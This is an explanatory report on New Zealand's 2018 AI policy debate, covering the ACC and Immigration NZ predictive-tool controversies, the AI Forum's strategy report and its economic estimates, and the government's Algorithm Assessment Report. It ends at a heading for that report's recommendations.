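# New Zealand AI policy in 2018: the AI Forum report, the Algorithm Assessment Report and the debate over oversight and strategy

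## Why New Zealand examined AI and government algorithms in 2018

Two reports examined artificial intelligence (AI) and algorithms in New Zealand in 2018. In May the AI Forum of New Zealand, a body of companies, universities and public agencies, published *Artificial Intelligence: Shaping a Future New Zealand* and called for a national AI strategy. In October Stats NZ, the national statistics office, and the Department of Internal Affairs published the *Algorithm Assessment Report*, the country's first cross-government review of algorithms. An algorithm is a procedure or formula for solving a problem or carrying out a task, and government agencies usually run theirs on computers. The review followed two public disputes over tools that agencies used to make predictions about people or rank them.

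### The institutions and ministers

Liz MacPherson, chief executive of Stats NZ, and Colin MacDonald, chief executive of Internal Affairs, led the government's review. As Government Chief Data Steward, MacPherson led work on how agencies manage and use data. MacDonald led work on government technology as Government Chief Digital Officer. The data role was new, and Stats NZ's *Empowering agencies to use data more effectively* says the State Services Commissioner appointed its first holder in July 2017. The digital role dated back to at least 2015, when its holder set up a group of chief executives to work on data and technology, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Data leadership*.

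The chief executives of other agencies, not the two officers, remained responsible for their agencies' data. Many of the public servants the Office of the Auditor-General interviewed were confused about what the officers were supposed to do. Cabinet agreed only in September 2018, when the review was well under way, that the Chief Data Steward could set mandatory data standards.

Clare Curran, who held the Government Digital Services portfolio, and James Shaw, the Minister of Statistics, commissioned the review together. Curran had also launched the AI Forum's report on 2 May 2018.

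### Rules, risk scores and machine learning

Officials used the word "algorithm" for things of very different complexity. The simplest is a business rule, which people write and apply with little discretion. Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018) gives the example of a payroll system that multiplies thirty hours by $20 an hour to get $600, a calculation with one right answer that anyone can check.

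A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a future event is for a person or case. Banks use risk scores to estimate the chance that a borrower will not repay a loan. A bank cannot check a score against one borrower's outcome, because a person with a 10 percent chance of default may still default. It has to compare its scores with the outcomes of many borrowers.

In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in past examples that no programmer spelled out. For example, an online bookshop can use millions of purchases to work out which title to recommend next. The categories overlap because "risk score" describes a result and "machine learning" describes a method. Stats NZ used the bank's credit score to illustrate learned prediction, but people can also make a risk score by hand, choosing the factors and points themselves, which became important in the immigration case.

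Predictions about a person rest largely on what other people did, which can introduce bias. If police have watched one group more closely than another, arrest records will show more offending in that group, and a model built on those records will reproduce the difference. John Edwards, the official responsible for overseeing New Zealand's privacy law, made this point about criminal justice data in *Panel Presentation by the Privacy Commissioner* (2018). He also noted that a system that is right 98 percent of the time still gets 2,000 people wrong in every 100,000.

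People who cannot find out what counted against them have little to contest on appeal. Edwards cited the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis after a commercial tool called Compas rated him a high risk. The company behind Compas kept the details of its method secret. Loomis's lawyer argued that Loomis should be able to examine and challenge the method, but the state's Supreme Court ruled against him.

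### The accident compensation tool, 2017

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is New Zealand's public injury insurer and handles about two million claims a year. In September 2017 a New Zealand Herald investigation, which the Otago Daily Times carried as *Privacy fears over ACC secret computer*, revealed that ACC staff were using a computer model to predict how long injured people would remain clients. A consultant had built the version in use in 2014 from past claims. ACC would not explain in detail to the newspaper how the model worked, or say whether anyone had checked it for bias.

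The next day, the NZ Herald reported that the model drew on 364,000 claims from April 2007 to May 2013, and that its factors included diagnosis, age, type of work and injury history. Clients had signed a privacy notice that mentioned a claims database but not predictive modelling. ACC said in *How we use predictive analytics to improve our clients' experience* that it did not use ethnicity or gender. It dated the last external review to 2013 on one page, but to 2014 in *We're using a predictive modelling tool to better support our clients, faster*.

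ACC later described the steps in Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Agency Submissions* (2018). The first tool estimates the chance that a claim will lead to weekly compensation payments. If the chance reaches ACC's threshold, which was 30 percent at the time, a second tool estimates how long the payments will last for that client and injury. A third applies fixed rules to that estimate and other facts about the claim, and lists the claims where recovery seems off track, about 2,000 on average. A case owner then decides what to do.

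Critics worried about that last step. Warren Forster, a lawyer for injured claimants, argued that managers had targets for getting people off the scheme, and that combining these with predictions could push staff to end support too early. ACC replied that case owners had no individual targets for the length of claims, but acknowledged that they worked towards local and regional ones. The minister responsible, Michael Woodhouse, denied that the model limited anyone's entitlements. He also disputed that it made predictions, telling RNZ in *ACC accused of using model to get people off its books* (2017) that "it gives a guide".

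The press reports identified no client who had lost support because of a score. ACC's evidence for the benefits was also limited. It said the average time to set up weekly compensation had fallen from 11 days to seven, and client satisfaction had risen from 68 to 78 percent. But these are before-and-after figures, and ACC told the 2018 review that it did not try to isolate the effect of its algorithms.

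Researchers in law, philosophy and computer science at the University of Otago responded to the affair with a statement, *ACC's computer-aided decision-making questioned*. It set out six questions that any agency should be able to answer about such a tool, including how accurate it is, whether the agency can explain it well enough for a client to appeal, and whether it discriminates by age, ethnicity or gender. The researchers warned that staff who work with a fairly accurate system easily slip into "autopilot", so that the human decision becomes a formality. They also held that removing bias by age, ethnicity or gender always reduces accuracy somewhat, so an agency would have to decide how to balance the two and defend its decision.

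### Immigration New Zealand's "harm model", 2018

The second dispute began on 5 April 2018, when RNZ, the public broadcaster, published *Immigration NZ using data system to predict likely troublemakers*. Immigration New Zealand had been piloting the system for 18 months, using data about overstayers, people who remain in the country unlawfully. RNZ reported that the data included age, gender and ethnicity, and that the agency aimed to identify groups likely to commit crime or run up hospital debts. Alistair Murray, a compliance manager, said staff would build a profile of such people and move to deport others who matched it "at the first available opportunity". He denied that this was racial profiling. The Immigration Minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, learned of the pilot from RNZ that morning.

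About 11,000 people were in the country unlawfully, and Heron (2018), in *Independent Review*, put the agency's capacity at 500 to 700 compulsory deportations a year, so it had to rank cases in some way. Everyone in the pilot was already liable for deportation, so the dispute was about whom officers should pursue first and on what grounds.

The next day the agency confirmed that the modelling had led to "high priority" deportations, though it had not counted them, RNZ reported in *Confirmation overstayers deported using profiling programme* (2018). It stressed that immigration officers made every decision and that people could appeal. Edwards told RNZ that his office, which was already studying predictive modelling across the public sector, had not known of this pilot. He thought such a tool might prove less biased than officers' own judgement, but too little was known about it to tell.

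On 9 April Lees-Galloway put the pilot on hold. He said that neither race nor nationality was a criterion, and that the tool was "a spreadsheet that they put some information into" rather than a sophisticated algorithm, according to RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018). He did not believe that the agency had taken legal advice before starting the pilot. Deportations had risen from 564 in 2016 to 827 in 2017, but officials could not attribute any significant change to the pilot.

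The statistician Thomas Lumley read the released spreadsheet and found that it added up points across categories, with little sign that anyone had weighted them by expert knowledge or fitted them to data. In *The Immigration NZ model*, Lumley (2018) wrote of the minister's description: "That's not a defence; it's an indictment." A crude points table can affect as many people as a more sophisticated algorithm, without the testing that might justify its use. Lumley did not oppose models in general, and thought a well-built one, open to independent audit, could be more accountable than the decisions of individual officers.

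Documents that RNZ obtained under the Official Information Act complicated the denials about nationality. By July the agency had scrapped the work, and RNZ's *Immigration dumps controversial deportation analytical tool* (2018) described two pilots, one aimed at Indian students. At its weekly meetings, a compliance team in the north had used a separate points matrix whose criteria included "whether the suspect is Indian". The agency said the Privacy Commissioner had found no racial profiling in the analytical tool.

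The record therefore supports a narrower account than either side gave in April. Staff did use nationality to rank cases in at least one matrix, while the released harm spreadsheet used age and gender. Prediction was partly a goal for later. One internal document described the data as a way to rank harm that had already occurred, with an "ambition" to forecast future harm. Nobody established how many people the tools moved up the deportation queue. When Michael Heron QC examined the compliance division that December, after two unrelated deportation cases, he found officers working with no data tools and an imprecise list of priorities. He recommended a system that ranked cases by risk of harm, based on sound intelligence, which was also what the pilot had aimed to do.

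### What ministers approved in May 2018

On 7 May the ministers for statistics, digital services, justice and social development met to discuss a common approach to data and algorithms. A week later MacPherson and MacDonald sent Shaw and Curran a short paper, *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018). They asked the two ministers to forward the paper to five colleagues and to commission the Chief Data Steward, in partnership with the Chief Digital Officer, to review the algorithms that agencies were already using. Their reason was that many agencies used algorithms to help make decisions, often tools they had built for themselves, and there was no central record of the tools or the decisions they supported.

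The paper does not mention ACC's model or the immigration pilot. In a later conference paper, Vince G. and colleagues at Stats NZ write that "concern about data use" led the government to take stock, and they cite the speech in which Edwards discussed the immigration case. The timing also suggests a link, but no document states that either dispute caused the review.

Officials gave no list of exclusions. The limits came from the design:

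- The work would start with "core" agencies and report back by the end of July, leaving the rest of government for later.
- It would look first where algorithms had most effect on decisions and where agencies themselves saw a need for assurance.
- It covered government only, so banks, insurers and online platforms fell outside it.
- The AI Forum's recommendations went to a separate action plan, which Internal Affairs and the business ministry were preparing.

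Officials blacked out parts of the released text, and the rest contains no proposal for outsiders to test the algorithms. The questionnaire that agencies received in June counted any tool with AI or machine learning as within the main focus. But in August 2019 officials told a reviewer for the Open Government Partnership that they had "no capacity" to extend the work to AI, according to the partnership's *Review of Government Use of Algorithms*. The partnership is an international programme in which governments make public commitments to openness.

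### The six principles

Officials proposed to measure agencies against six principles that the Chief Data Steward and the Privacy Commissioner issued that same month, as *Principles for the safe and effective use of data and analytics* (2018):

1. Deliver clear public benefit. Agencies should be able to demonstrate a benefit, consider the views of those affected, and check policies for fairness and bias. They should also embed te ao Māori, the Māori world view, through a Treaty-based partnership, in which the Crown works with Māori as partners under the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840.
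2. Ensure data is fit for purpose. Decision-makers should know how staff collected the data and how accurate and complete it is, and take special care when they reuse it for something new.
3. Focus on people. Agencies should protect the privacy of the people behind the data and keep personal information only as long as necessary.
4. Maintain transparency. New Zealanders should know what data agencies hold about them and how they use it, and explanations of decisions should be in plain language.
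5. Understand the limitations. Agencies should regularly check for bias and for over-reliance on correlations.
6. Retain human oversight. Significant decisions should involve human judgement, and analytical tools "should never entirely replace human oversight".

Both disputed tools would have met much of the sixth principle, since a case owner or an immigration officer made the final decision. They fell short most clearly on the fourth. The principles were guidance, and the document names no body to check whether agencies follow them. Edwards wanted more than guidance. In April he had told RNZ that existing law did "a pretty good job" because it already bound agencies to natural justice. But in its May submission on the Privacy Bill, his office asked Parliament for algorithmic transparency and a right to object to automated processing, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report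 2018* (2018) records. By July he was describing "a gap in our legislation".

### From 2017 to October 2018

- July 2017: the chief executive of Stats NZ becomes Government Chief Data Steward.
- September 2017: the Herald reports on ACC's prediction model, and Otago researchers publish their six questions.
- 5 to 9 April 2018: RNZ reveals the immigration pilot, and the minister puts it on hold.
- 2 May 2018: Curran launches the AI Forum's report.
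- 14 May 2018: officials propose a review of government algorithms.
- 23 May 2018: Curran and Shaw announce it as an "urgent algorithm stocktake", with a first stage due by August.
- June and July 2018: 14 agencies answer a standard set of questions about their algorithms.
- 6 July 2018: RNZ reports that Immigration New Zealand has scrapped its modelling work.
- 25 October 2018: Stats NZ and Internal Affairs publish the *Algorithm Assessment Report*.

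## The AI Forum's case for a national strategy

The AI Forum of New Zealand's *Shaping a Future New Zealand* (2018) argued mainly for a national AI strategy, a government plan that coordinates research, skills, investment, public-sector use and rules for AI. New Zealand had no such plan, and the Forum began its case with what other governments were doing. Canada had set aside CA$125 million for AI in its 2017 budget. Singapore had promised up to SG$150 million over five years, and South Korea a trillion won, about NZ$1.2 billion. France announced a €1.5 billion plan while the Forum was finishing the report.

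The country also had few AI experts. By one estimate, 85 of the roughly 22,000 people worldwide with a doctorate and expertise in AI were in New Zealand. The Forum wanted a national structure to bring scattered university teams together. It feared that by the time the teams brought their research to market, global technology companies would already be selling an equivalent as a cheap cloud service. Government agencies' use of AI was "disconnected and sparsely deployed". In business, only 36 percent of the organisations the Forum surveyed said their boards were discussing AI.

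The Forum's strongest argument for a national strategy was the need for coordination. A small country cannot outspend its competitors, but it can avoid duplicating work, and nobody in New Zealand was responsible for ensuring that it did. Ben Reid, the Forum's executive director, warned at the launch that the country might struggle against others that had invested, the NZ Herald reported.

The foreign examples show that governments were spending money on AI, but they provide very little evidence of what that spending achieved. Most of the plans were only a year or two old. The United States, whose companies led the world in private AI investment, had "no clear national strategy", as the Forum itself noted.

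### Who paid for the report

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment supported the research, along with ANZ bank, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Auckland's economic development agency and the industry association NZTech. The Forum was less than a year old and had 43 member organisations, according to *New Zealand unprepared for AI* (Putt, 2018). The market research firm IDC ran the interviews and surveys, and the consultancy Sapere did the economic analysis with an independent economist, Aaron Schiff.

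Several of these backers sold AI or had begun to use it, so they stood to gain from faster adoption. The heads of ANZ and Microsoft in New Zealand wrote forewords, and some of the case studies describe the sponsors' products. The ministry funded the work and peer-reviewed its economics. Every reviewer the Forum thanks was a funder, a project partner or one of the analysts.

### The interviews and surveys

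IDC interviewed 46 people active in AI, from universities, technology suppliers, consultancies and organisations that used the technology. It also ran a 20-question online survey, distributed through NZTech, the ministry and IDC to firms that were using or considering AI. Nearly half the respondents worked in information media or telecommunications. The Forum does not give the number of replies. It describes the sample as "primarily large enterprises" in the main text, but in the appendix as evenly spread by size, with 30 percent of firms employing fewer than 20 people.

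A third source was a regional IDC survey from June 2017, with 50 respondents in New Zealand. It covered companies with at least 100 employees and left out any that did not intend to adopt AI.

The Forum admitted that its sample leaned towards early adopters, so its finding that over 20 percent of organisations had adopted AI is almost certainly too high for the economy as a whole. The 36 percent figure for boards discussing AI is probably too high as well, which helps the Forum's case, because boards outside the sample were probably discussing it even less. But the survey cannot show whether the boards that were not discussing AI were complacent, as the Forum's interviewees believed, or had sensibly concluded that AI did not yet matter to them.

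The Forum wrote that most New Zealanders were ambivalent about AI, and cited the 68 percent of respondents who worried about biased, unfair or inaccurate decisions. The sample doesn't support that inference, because the respondents answered for organisations with an interest in AI and nobody had polled the public.

### The estimate of $22.5 to $53.6 billion

Headlines cited an increase in GDP from AI of "up to $54 billion" by 2035. Sapere's full range was $22.5 billion to $53.6 billion, in 2015 dollars, across 18 industries that did not include public administration. These estimates are for the extra output in 2035 alone, compared with an economy that uses no AI.

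Sapere treated AI as additional labour. If software takes over some of an industry's tasks, its workers can do others, and total output rises. To put numbers on this, Sapere adapted a growth model from the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001. Hanson imagined a range of jobs, with computers doing those where people have the smallest advantage and people doing the rest. In steady growth, and with symbols close to the Forum's, his equation becomes:

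g = [a + p(1 − b)h − pbc] / (1 − β − pb)

Here g is the industry's growth rate, a the growth of general technology, h the growth of human labour and c the yearly change in the cost of computing. The terms p and β measure how much output depends on labour and on other capital, and b is the share of work that AI can do. Since c is negative, its term adds to growth. An industry can afford more AI labour as computing gets cheaper. The b in the denominator adds a little more, because a growing industry buys more AI and grows further.

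For manufacturing, Sapere used a = 0.74, h = −0.54, p = 0.40 and β = 0.35. It assumed that computing costs fall by 20 percent a year in every industry. With no AI, growth is (0.74 − 0.22) / 0.65, or 0.8 percent a year. Sapere chose the value of a so that this rate would match the industry's growth from 1991 to 2015. The table adds the two AI scenarios. Its dollar results come from Figure.NZ's *Estimated economic impact of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, where Sapere's data appeared.

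| Manufacturing scenario | Share of work AI can do (b) | Growth per year | Extra output in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.8% | none |
| Low uptake | 6.3% | 1.7% | $2.6 billion |
| High uptake | 12.6% | 2.6% | $6.3 billion |

Sapere moved each industry from the first rate to the higher one along an S-shaped curve that reaches half of full uptake in 2025 and full uptake in 2035.

Nearly all the gain comes from the assumed fall in computing costs. If costs stayed flat, the same formula would give manufacturing growth of 0.86 percent in the low scenario, barely above the 0.81 percent it gives without AI.

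The other decisive input is b, which Sapere built in three steps:

1. It matched each industry's occupations to those in a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. Sapere read each probability as the share of that occupation's work that AI could do, which is a different thing.
2. It scaled the result down by each industry's capacity to absorb new technology, judged by how many firms said they had reorganised to support innovation.
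3. It multiplied by 0.2 for the low scenario and 0.4 for the high one.

The last factor is the only difference Sapere states between the low and high totals. Sapere described the factor's two values as its own assessment of realistic uptake and gave no data for them. Doubling the factor more than doubles the total, in part because growth compounds. The range therefore shows how the total changes when one judgement changes and every other assumption stays fixed.

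Frey and Osborne's figures were in dispute. They put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation. *The Potential Economic Impacts of AI* (2018), a companion review by the same economists, reported that researchers who looked at tasks instead of whole occupations arrived at 9 percent across 21 countries. Frey and Osborne rated the work of bookkeeping and accounting clerks as 98 percent automatable, but only 24 percent of those clerks could do their jobs without dealing with other people.

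The model also assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over find equally productive work in the same industry. Pilcher (2018), in *Can NZ catch the AI Express?*, said some might call this "a bold assumption". But it matters less than the assumption about costs. If none of the displaced manufacturing workers found other work in the industry, and they left evenly over 20 years, the extra growth calculated with the formula would fall by roughly a quarter, though the formula does not measure what happens to the workers.

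The larger problem for the Forum's case is that Sapere's baseline was a country without AI, not one that leaves AI adoption to the market. The $54 billion therefore does not measure what a strategy would add. Sapere called its results the "size of the prize", and Figure.NZ warned readers not to treat them as forecasts. But an article on NZTech's website later described the upper figure for finance, $6.4 billion, as a benefit "predicted for New Zealand".

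The international figures in the main report also call for caution. The Forum attributed a US$15.7 trillion estimate for the world economy in 2035 to Accenture, but the companion review credits the estimate to PwC and gives the year as 2030. The main report also omits a study, covered in the review, that put AI's worldwide impact at only US$1.5 trillion to US$3 trillion over ten years.

### One million jobs against ten million

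The Forum's firmest conclusion was that AI would not cause mass unemployment. Mobile phones, household broadband and business computing had each taken about 13 years to spread through New Zealand. Learning to use a technology well takes longer. Manufacturers took some 30 years to redesign their factories around electric motors. By 2012, 96 percent of businesses used the internet, but only 34 percent sold anything online. The Forum concluded that AI would take 20 to 40 years to have its full effect on employment.

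The Forum argued that the labour market changes enormously over 40 years even without AI. Farming, forestry and fishing employed nearly 40 percent of workers at the end of the nineteenth century and now employ about 7 percent. Almost all of the 21,000 typing and stenography jobs that existed in 1966 have gone. The Forum expected normal change to displace more than ten million jobs over 40 years, so even a worst case of a million jobs lost to AI would be only a tenth of the total.

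The Forum did not explain the one million figure, but it is close to 46 percent of the roughly 2.4 million jobs in the country at the time. In 2015 NZIER, an economic institute, had used Frey and Osborne's method to estimate that 46 percent of New Zealand jobs were at high risk of automation. The ten million figure is harder to follow, because official data for 2013 to 2016 show businesses eliminating about 494,000 jobs a year, which comes to ten million in 20 years and nearly 20 million in 40. On the Forum's own figures, one million jobs would be about a twentieth of the 40-year total, not a tenth.

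The comparison is misleading because the official count includes seasonal and temporary work, so a fruit-picking job that ends each autumn and returns each summer adds to the total every year. The count also includes jobs that firms replaced. Over those four years, businesses created about 52,000 more jobs a year than they eliminated. Losing a million jobs over 20 years would mean losing 50,000 a year, which would cancel almost all of that growth. Over 40 years, the same loss would cancel about half. The Forum also expected AI to create jobs, but it could not directly estimate how many outside the technology sector.

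People who lose a job to technology do not always recover as well as people who change jobs in the ordinary way. The companion review quotes American research that found displaced workers still earning at least 10 percent less after a decade. The OECD had found that most displaced workers in New Zealand got new jobs within two years but took larger pay cuts than those in other countries, and that half received no redundancy pay. The Forum reported these findings but saw "no obvious reason" why existing support policies would not cope. It still passed on the OECD's advice to consider unemployment insurance and longer notice periods.

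The Forum also counted the benefits of AI over a period ending in 2035, but the job losses over one that could run 20 years longer. The two estimates are compatible, since Sapere capped the share of jobs AI could take over in any industry at 16 percent, but a reader who saw only the highlights would have seen a large gain arriving soon and jobs disappearing slowly.

### Criticism, and what came later

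The most detailed criticism appeared on the Adapt Research blog four days after the launch. *A response to the AI Forum NZ's 'Shaping a Future New Zealand'* (2018) praised the report as a readable survey but objected to the jobs chapter, saying that analyses of "spurious accuracy" led to a conclusion that seemed "predetermined". The writer argued that nobody could know how AI would affect employment over 20 years, so the country should plan for mass unemployment just as it would insure against any other risk. The writer also faulted the Forum for putting the economy before society and for saying little about manipulation and disinformation, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns.

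The Forum appears not to have published a reply. Its report addresses part of the complaint by proposing a discussion of "trigger points" at which evidence of harm should lead to a change of policy, but it does not say what those points might be.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand*, Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin (2021) were more cautious and doubted attempts to quantify how many jobs AI would displace, though they thought it safe to predict that people would still be working for the foreseeable future.

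The kinds of work at risk have changed more than the Forum expected. Its economists estimated that AI could do 3.4 to 6.7 percent of the work in professional services, one of the lowest shares, and the Forum listed creativity among people's lasting advantages over computers. By 2025, tools such as ChatGPT and Claude were producing policy briefs, analytical reports and software code in seconds, according to the University of Auckland's *New Zealand's AI advantage* (2025). The article suggests that New Zealand may be well placed because so much of its economy depends on physical work. In 2018 the usual view was that labouring jobs were most exposed.

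The evidence on total employment remains mixed. Henderson (2025), in *What the rise of AI means for the future of work*, argues that AI differs from earlier automation because it reaches intellectual and creative jobs. In a longer study for the Maxim Institute, a think tank, Henderson expects unemployment to rise because AI will create fewer jobs than it displaces. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had once feared would not come, according to The Spinoff's *Which jobs are most at risk from the irresistible rise of artificial intelligence?* In *New Zealand's AI moment* (2026), PwC reports that job advertisements related to AI more than doubled in New Zealand in a year, and expects AI to transform more jobs than it eliminates. Advertisements indicate demand for skills but do not show how far firms have reorganised their work, which was the slow step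 in the Forum's argument.

### The six themes

The Forum made 14 recommendations under six themes:

1. **Strategy.** Develop a national AI strategy within the government's wider digital strategy, coordinate university research and agencies' use of AI, and give AI a prominent place in the national cybersecurity strategy.
2. **Awareness.** Promote a "pragmatic" public discussion and do more research on AI's effects.
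3. **Adoption.** Produce how-to guides, educate company directors, and support small firms, startups and exporters.
4. **Data.** Release more public data, and investigate "data trusts", agreements that let public and private organisations exchange data safely.
5. **Talent.** Expand university courses, recruit abroad, teach AI in schools and attract a wider range of students.
6. **Law, ethics and society.** Set up an ethics working group, prepare workers for change, and review the law on autonomous weapons, accident compensation and copyright.

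The Forum did not estimate the cost of the strategy. It offered to host the public discussion, the best-practice groups and the ethics group, saying it was already neutral, though its list of sponsors makes that debatable. It wrote that Māori would need "active engagement" in discussions of AI because they were likely to hold a large share of the affected jobs. None of its recommendations mentions partnership under the Treaty of Waitangi. The closest is a proposal to offer AI courses at marae, Māori communal meeting places.

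### Safety, weapons and regulation

The Forum limited its study to narrow AI, systems that each perform a specific task. It called general AI, a machine that could match people at any intellectual task, "as yet theoretical", and cited a forecast that narrow applications would account for 99.5 percent of AI spending over the following decade. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT have since made this view outdated.

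The AI Forum was impatient with the debate over superintelligence, in which Elon Musk had called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation and Mark Zuckerberg had called such predictions irresponsible. The Forum thought such arguments mystified AI. It discussed them under barriers to adoption, without examining whether Musk might be right.

The AI Forum was more worried about nearer dangers. It urged policymakers to learn quickly about malicious uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, social media manipulation and radicalisation, and pointed out that private companies control much of the country's critical infrastructure. It noted that New Zealand had not joined the 22 countries that wanted new international law on autonomous weapons and an immediate moratorium on them, and recommended that the government consider a more prominent role in the campaign for both.

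The AI Forum's report called for rigorous testing and ways to stop defective systems, to reduce the risk of accidents. It also said that AI should arguably be used as soon as it was "just a little bit better" than the human alternative. It recommended that systems be able to explain their decisions, and criticised ACC for not explaining how its claims model worked.

The Forum was wary of legislating early. It warned that rules made in advance could have unintended effects and harm the country's competitiveness, whereas New Zealand's common law could adapt as cases arose. It preferred to leave each sector's regulator to learn about AI in its own field, and it complained that the existing ban on automated personal financial advice was stifling innovation. It described a University of Otago proposal for an agency to oversee the government's predictive tools, but did not include one in its recommendations.

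## The government's review of its own algorithms

In 2018 officials compiled the government's first central record of the algorithms its agencies used. In June and July they asked 14 agencies a standard set of questions, including ACC, Police, Corrections and the ministry that runs Immigration New Zealand. They then compared the answers with the six principles on data use. Each agency described its own algorithms and safeguards, and no outsider tested them.

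### What officials asked

Officials wanted as complete an account as possible of each agency's operational algorithms. They defined these as analytical processes that make or materially inform decisions with a significant effect on individuals or groups. They asked for just a few examples of business rules and of tools used only in research and policy work.

Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment* (2018) contains the questions put to agencies and the 14 submissions. Agencies had to say who built their tools, what safeguards applied, what benefits the tools brought, whether anyone had challenged a decision, and whether they expected to use AI. Officials did not ask how often a tool was wrong, whether its errors affected some groups more than others, or whether the agency had consulted the people affected. Agencies could volunteer this information, but none gave an error rate.

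The focus on operational algorithms also meant that some consequential tools got less attention. Police described an automated system that adds up scores for three elements of certain complaints to help decide whether to investigate them or close them early. Police cannot close a case early if its total is above a threshold, and an officer who wants to continue with a case below it must record a reason. Police listed the system as a business rule, so it does not appear among the operational algorithms, though it matters a good deal to victims whose cases are closed.

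### The 33 entries

The report's appendix has 33 entries, if each titled row counts as one.

| Agency | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | 7 | Estimating how long a client will need weekly payments |
| Internal Affairs | 6 | Comparing passport photos |
| Business, Innovation and Employment (including Immigration New Zealand) | 4 | Rating the risk of visa applications |
| Justice | 3 | Sorting people by how likely they are to pay fines |
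| Police | 3 | Estimating the risk of further family violence |
| Customs | 2 | Picking out parcels and travellers to check |
| Health | 2 | Ranking patients for elective surgery |
| Inland Revenue | 2 | Issuing automatic tax refunds |
| Social Development | 2 | Identifying school leavers who may need help |
| Corrections | 1 | Estimating the risk of reconviction |
| Education | 1 | Planning school bus routes |

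Oranga Tamariki, the children's ministry, reported none. The appendix does not list the Social Investment Agency or Stats NZ, both of which said they did not use algorithms to make decisions about individuals.

The total differs from the number of algorithms in use. The entry for elective surgery covers ten scoring tools, and the one for family violence covers two. ACC was still developing its automated claims approval and had not yet launched a tool that recommends support to clients.

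The appendix omits some tools, including three that Internal Affairs described, which rate the risk of businesses it regulates, such as gambling operators. The Ministry of Education described a trial near Gisborne in which a statistical model predicted which students might not gain a school qualification, so that staff could decide whom to offer a place on a support programme. Yet Stats NZ wrote that the ministry did not use algorithms to make operational decisions about individual children.

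### Ranking school leavers

The Ministry of Social Development uses machine learning to predict which school leavers risk long-term unemployment. The model uses a person's age, address and school history, whether their parents received a benefit, and whether anyone had reported concerns about the person to Oranga Tamariki. It rates the 10 percent most at risk as high risk, the next 10 percent as medium, the next 20 percent as low and the remaining 60 percent as very low.

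Of 1,000 school leavers, 100 would therefore be high risk, 100 medium, 200 low and 600 very low. The ministry refers the 400 rated high, medium or low to community organisations, which offer them help and receive funding according to the rating. The bands are fixed shares, so 100 people in every 1,000 are rated high risk even when jobs are plentiful. An organisation that disagrees with a rating after meeting the young person can ask the ministry to change it, and the ministry usually does.

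Stats NZ reported that the service worked best for people with a high rating, who did better in education and spent less time on a benefit than those who did not use it. It cited no study, though a Treasury evaluation by Dixon and Crichton, *Evaluation of the Impact of the Youth Service*, already existed. Evaluations of the service had produced mixed results, which led to changes in 2020, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Youth Service NEET impact evaluation*. Even a clear benefit from the service would not show that the model had picked the right people. The ministry later narrowed its referrals to the top 10 percent, according to its *How our Youth Service for NEET works*, so the same 1,000 leavers would now produce 100 referrals.

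### Predicting reconviction

Corrections built its score with the University of Canterbury in 1995. The score runs from 0 to just under 1 and estimates the probability that an offender will be reconvicted and re-imprisoned for new offending within five years. If the score is accurate, about 70 of every 100 people who score 0.7 will be reconvicted and re-imprisoned in that time. Corrections treats scores below 0.3 as low risk and scores of 0.7 or more as high. Staff use the score to help decide how closely to supervise someone, which rehabilitation programmes to offer and what security level to set, and it also informs parole decisions. Staff can override it if they know something that the score leaves out.

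The score draws on about 30 variables, most of them from a person's criminal record, such as age at first offence, number of convictions and time spent in prison. It also uses age and sex, but not ethnicity.

Leaving out ethnicity does not remove the bias that uneven policing puts into criminal records. Suppose 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit the same offence, but heavier policing in one leads to 40 convictions, compared with 20 in the other. People from the heavily policed neighbourhood will have longer records and higher scores for the same behaviour. Checking the scores against later convictions may not expose the problem, because the same policing affects those convictions too.

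Stats NZ acknowledged in general terms that historical data can carry bias. For this tool, it cited research that simple risk scales predict reoffending better than experts do, but gave no figures on the Corrections score's accuracy or on whether its errors differed between Māori and others. The American debate about Compas had centred on such differences, with critics accusing it of overstating the risk posed by Black prisoners compared with white ones, as the New Zealand Law Foundation notes.

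### Checking visa applications

Immigration New Zealand handles more than 800,000 visa applications a year. Its triage software applies risk rules to each temporary visa application and produces a rating, which determines how much checking an immigration officer does. One rule marks an application as high risk if the person has no acceptable travel document. The officer still decides whether to grant the visa.

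Stats NZ overstated the case when it wrote that the rating "has no relationship with decision-making", because officers who check more applications find more false statements. Suppose 5 percent of applications in each of two groups of 1,000 contain a false statement. If officers fully check every application in the first group and a tenth of those in the second, they will find about 50 false statements in the first and five in the second.

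According to the agency's submission, many of the rules came from statistical modelling of past decisions, a detail the report omits. If earlier officers had examined some kinds of applicant more closely, the model could rate those applicants as higher risk merely because they had received more scrutiny. The agency had some protection against this, because most of the modelled rules identified low-risk applicants, and each rule needed strong statistical support and a committee's approval. The agency was also considering approving low-risk applications automatically.

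### What the review found

Three-quarters of the agencies described their operational algorithms online. Many descriptions were hard to find unless the reader already knew what to look for, and some were too technical for most people.

Safeguards were weaker once a tool was in use. Every agency with operational algorithms had some kind of check during development, such as a privacy assessment or peer review. But only a minority described a formal process for considering a tool's limitations, and few reported reviewing their tools regularly. Inland Revenue acknowledged that it had no agency-wide documentation of its safeguards.

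Stats NZ found that none of the agencies' material mentioned considering the views of the people affected when developing or introducing algorithms. Officials had not asked about this, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that no consultation took place. Corrections had in fact raised the subject, writing that the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty, examined the department's score in 2004 and criticised the department for not consulting Māori while developing it. The Tribunal made no other adverse finding about the tool. The report omits the case, although it would have been the clearest example of why consultation mattered.

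Eight agencies expected to develop algorithms that use AI, five did not and one was unsure. In the published submissions, however, only seven clearly expected to build operational tools of this kind. Every agency except Corrections wanted more guidance from the centre of government. Corrections also saw no need for independent outside expertise, even though a score it produces can affect how long someone stays in prison.

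### The recommendations

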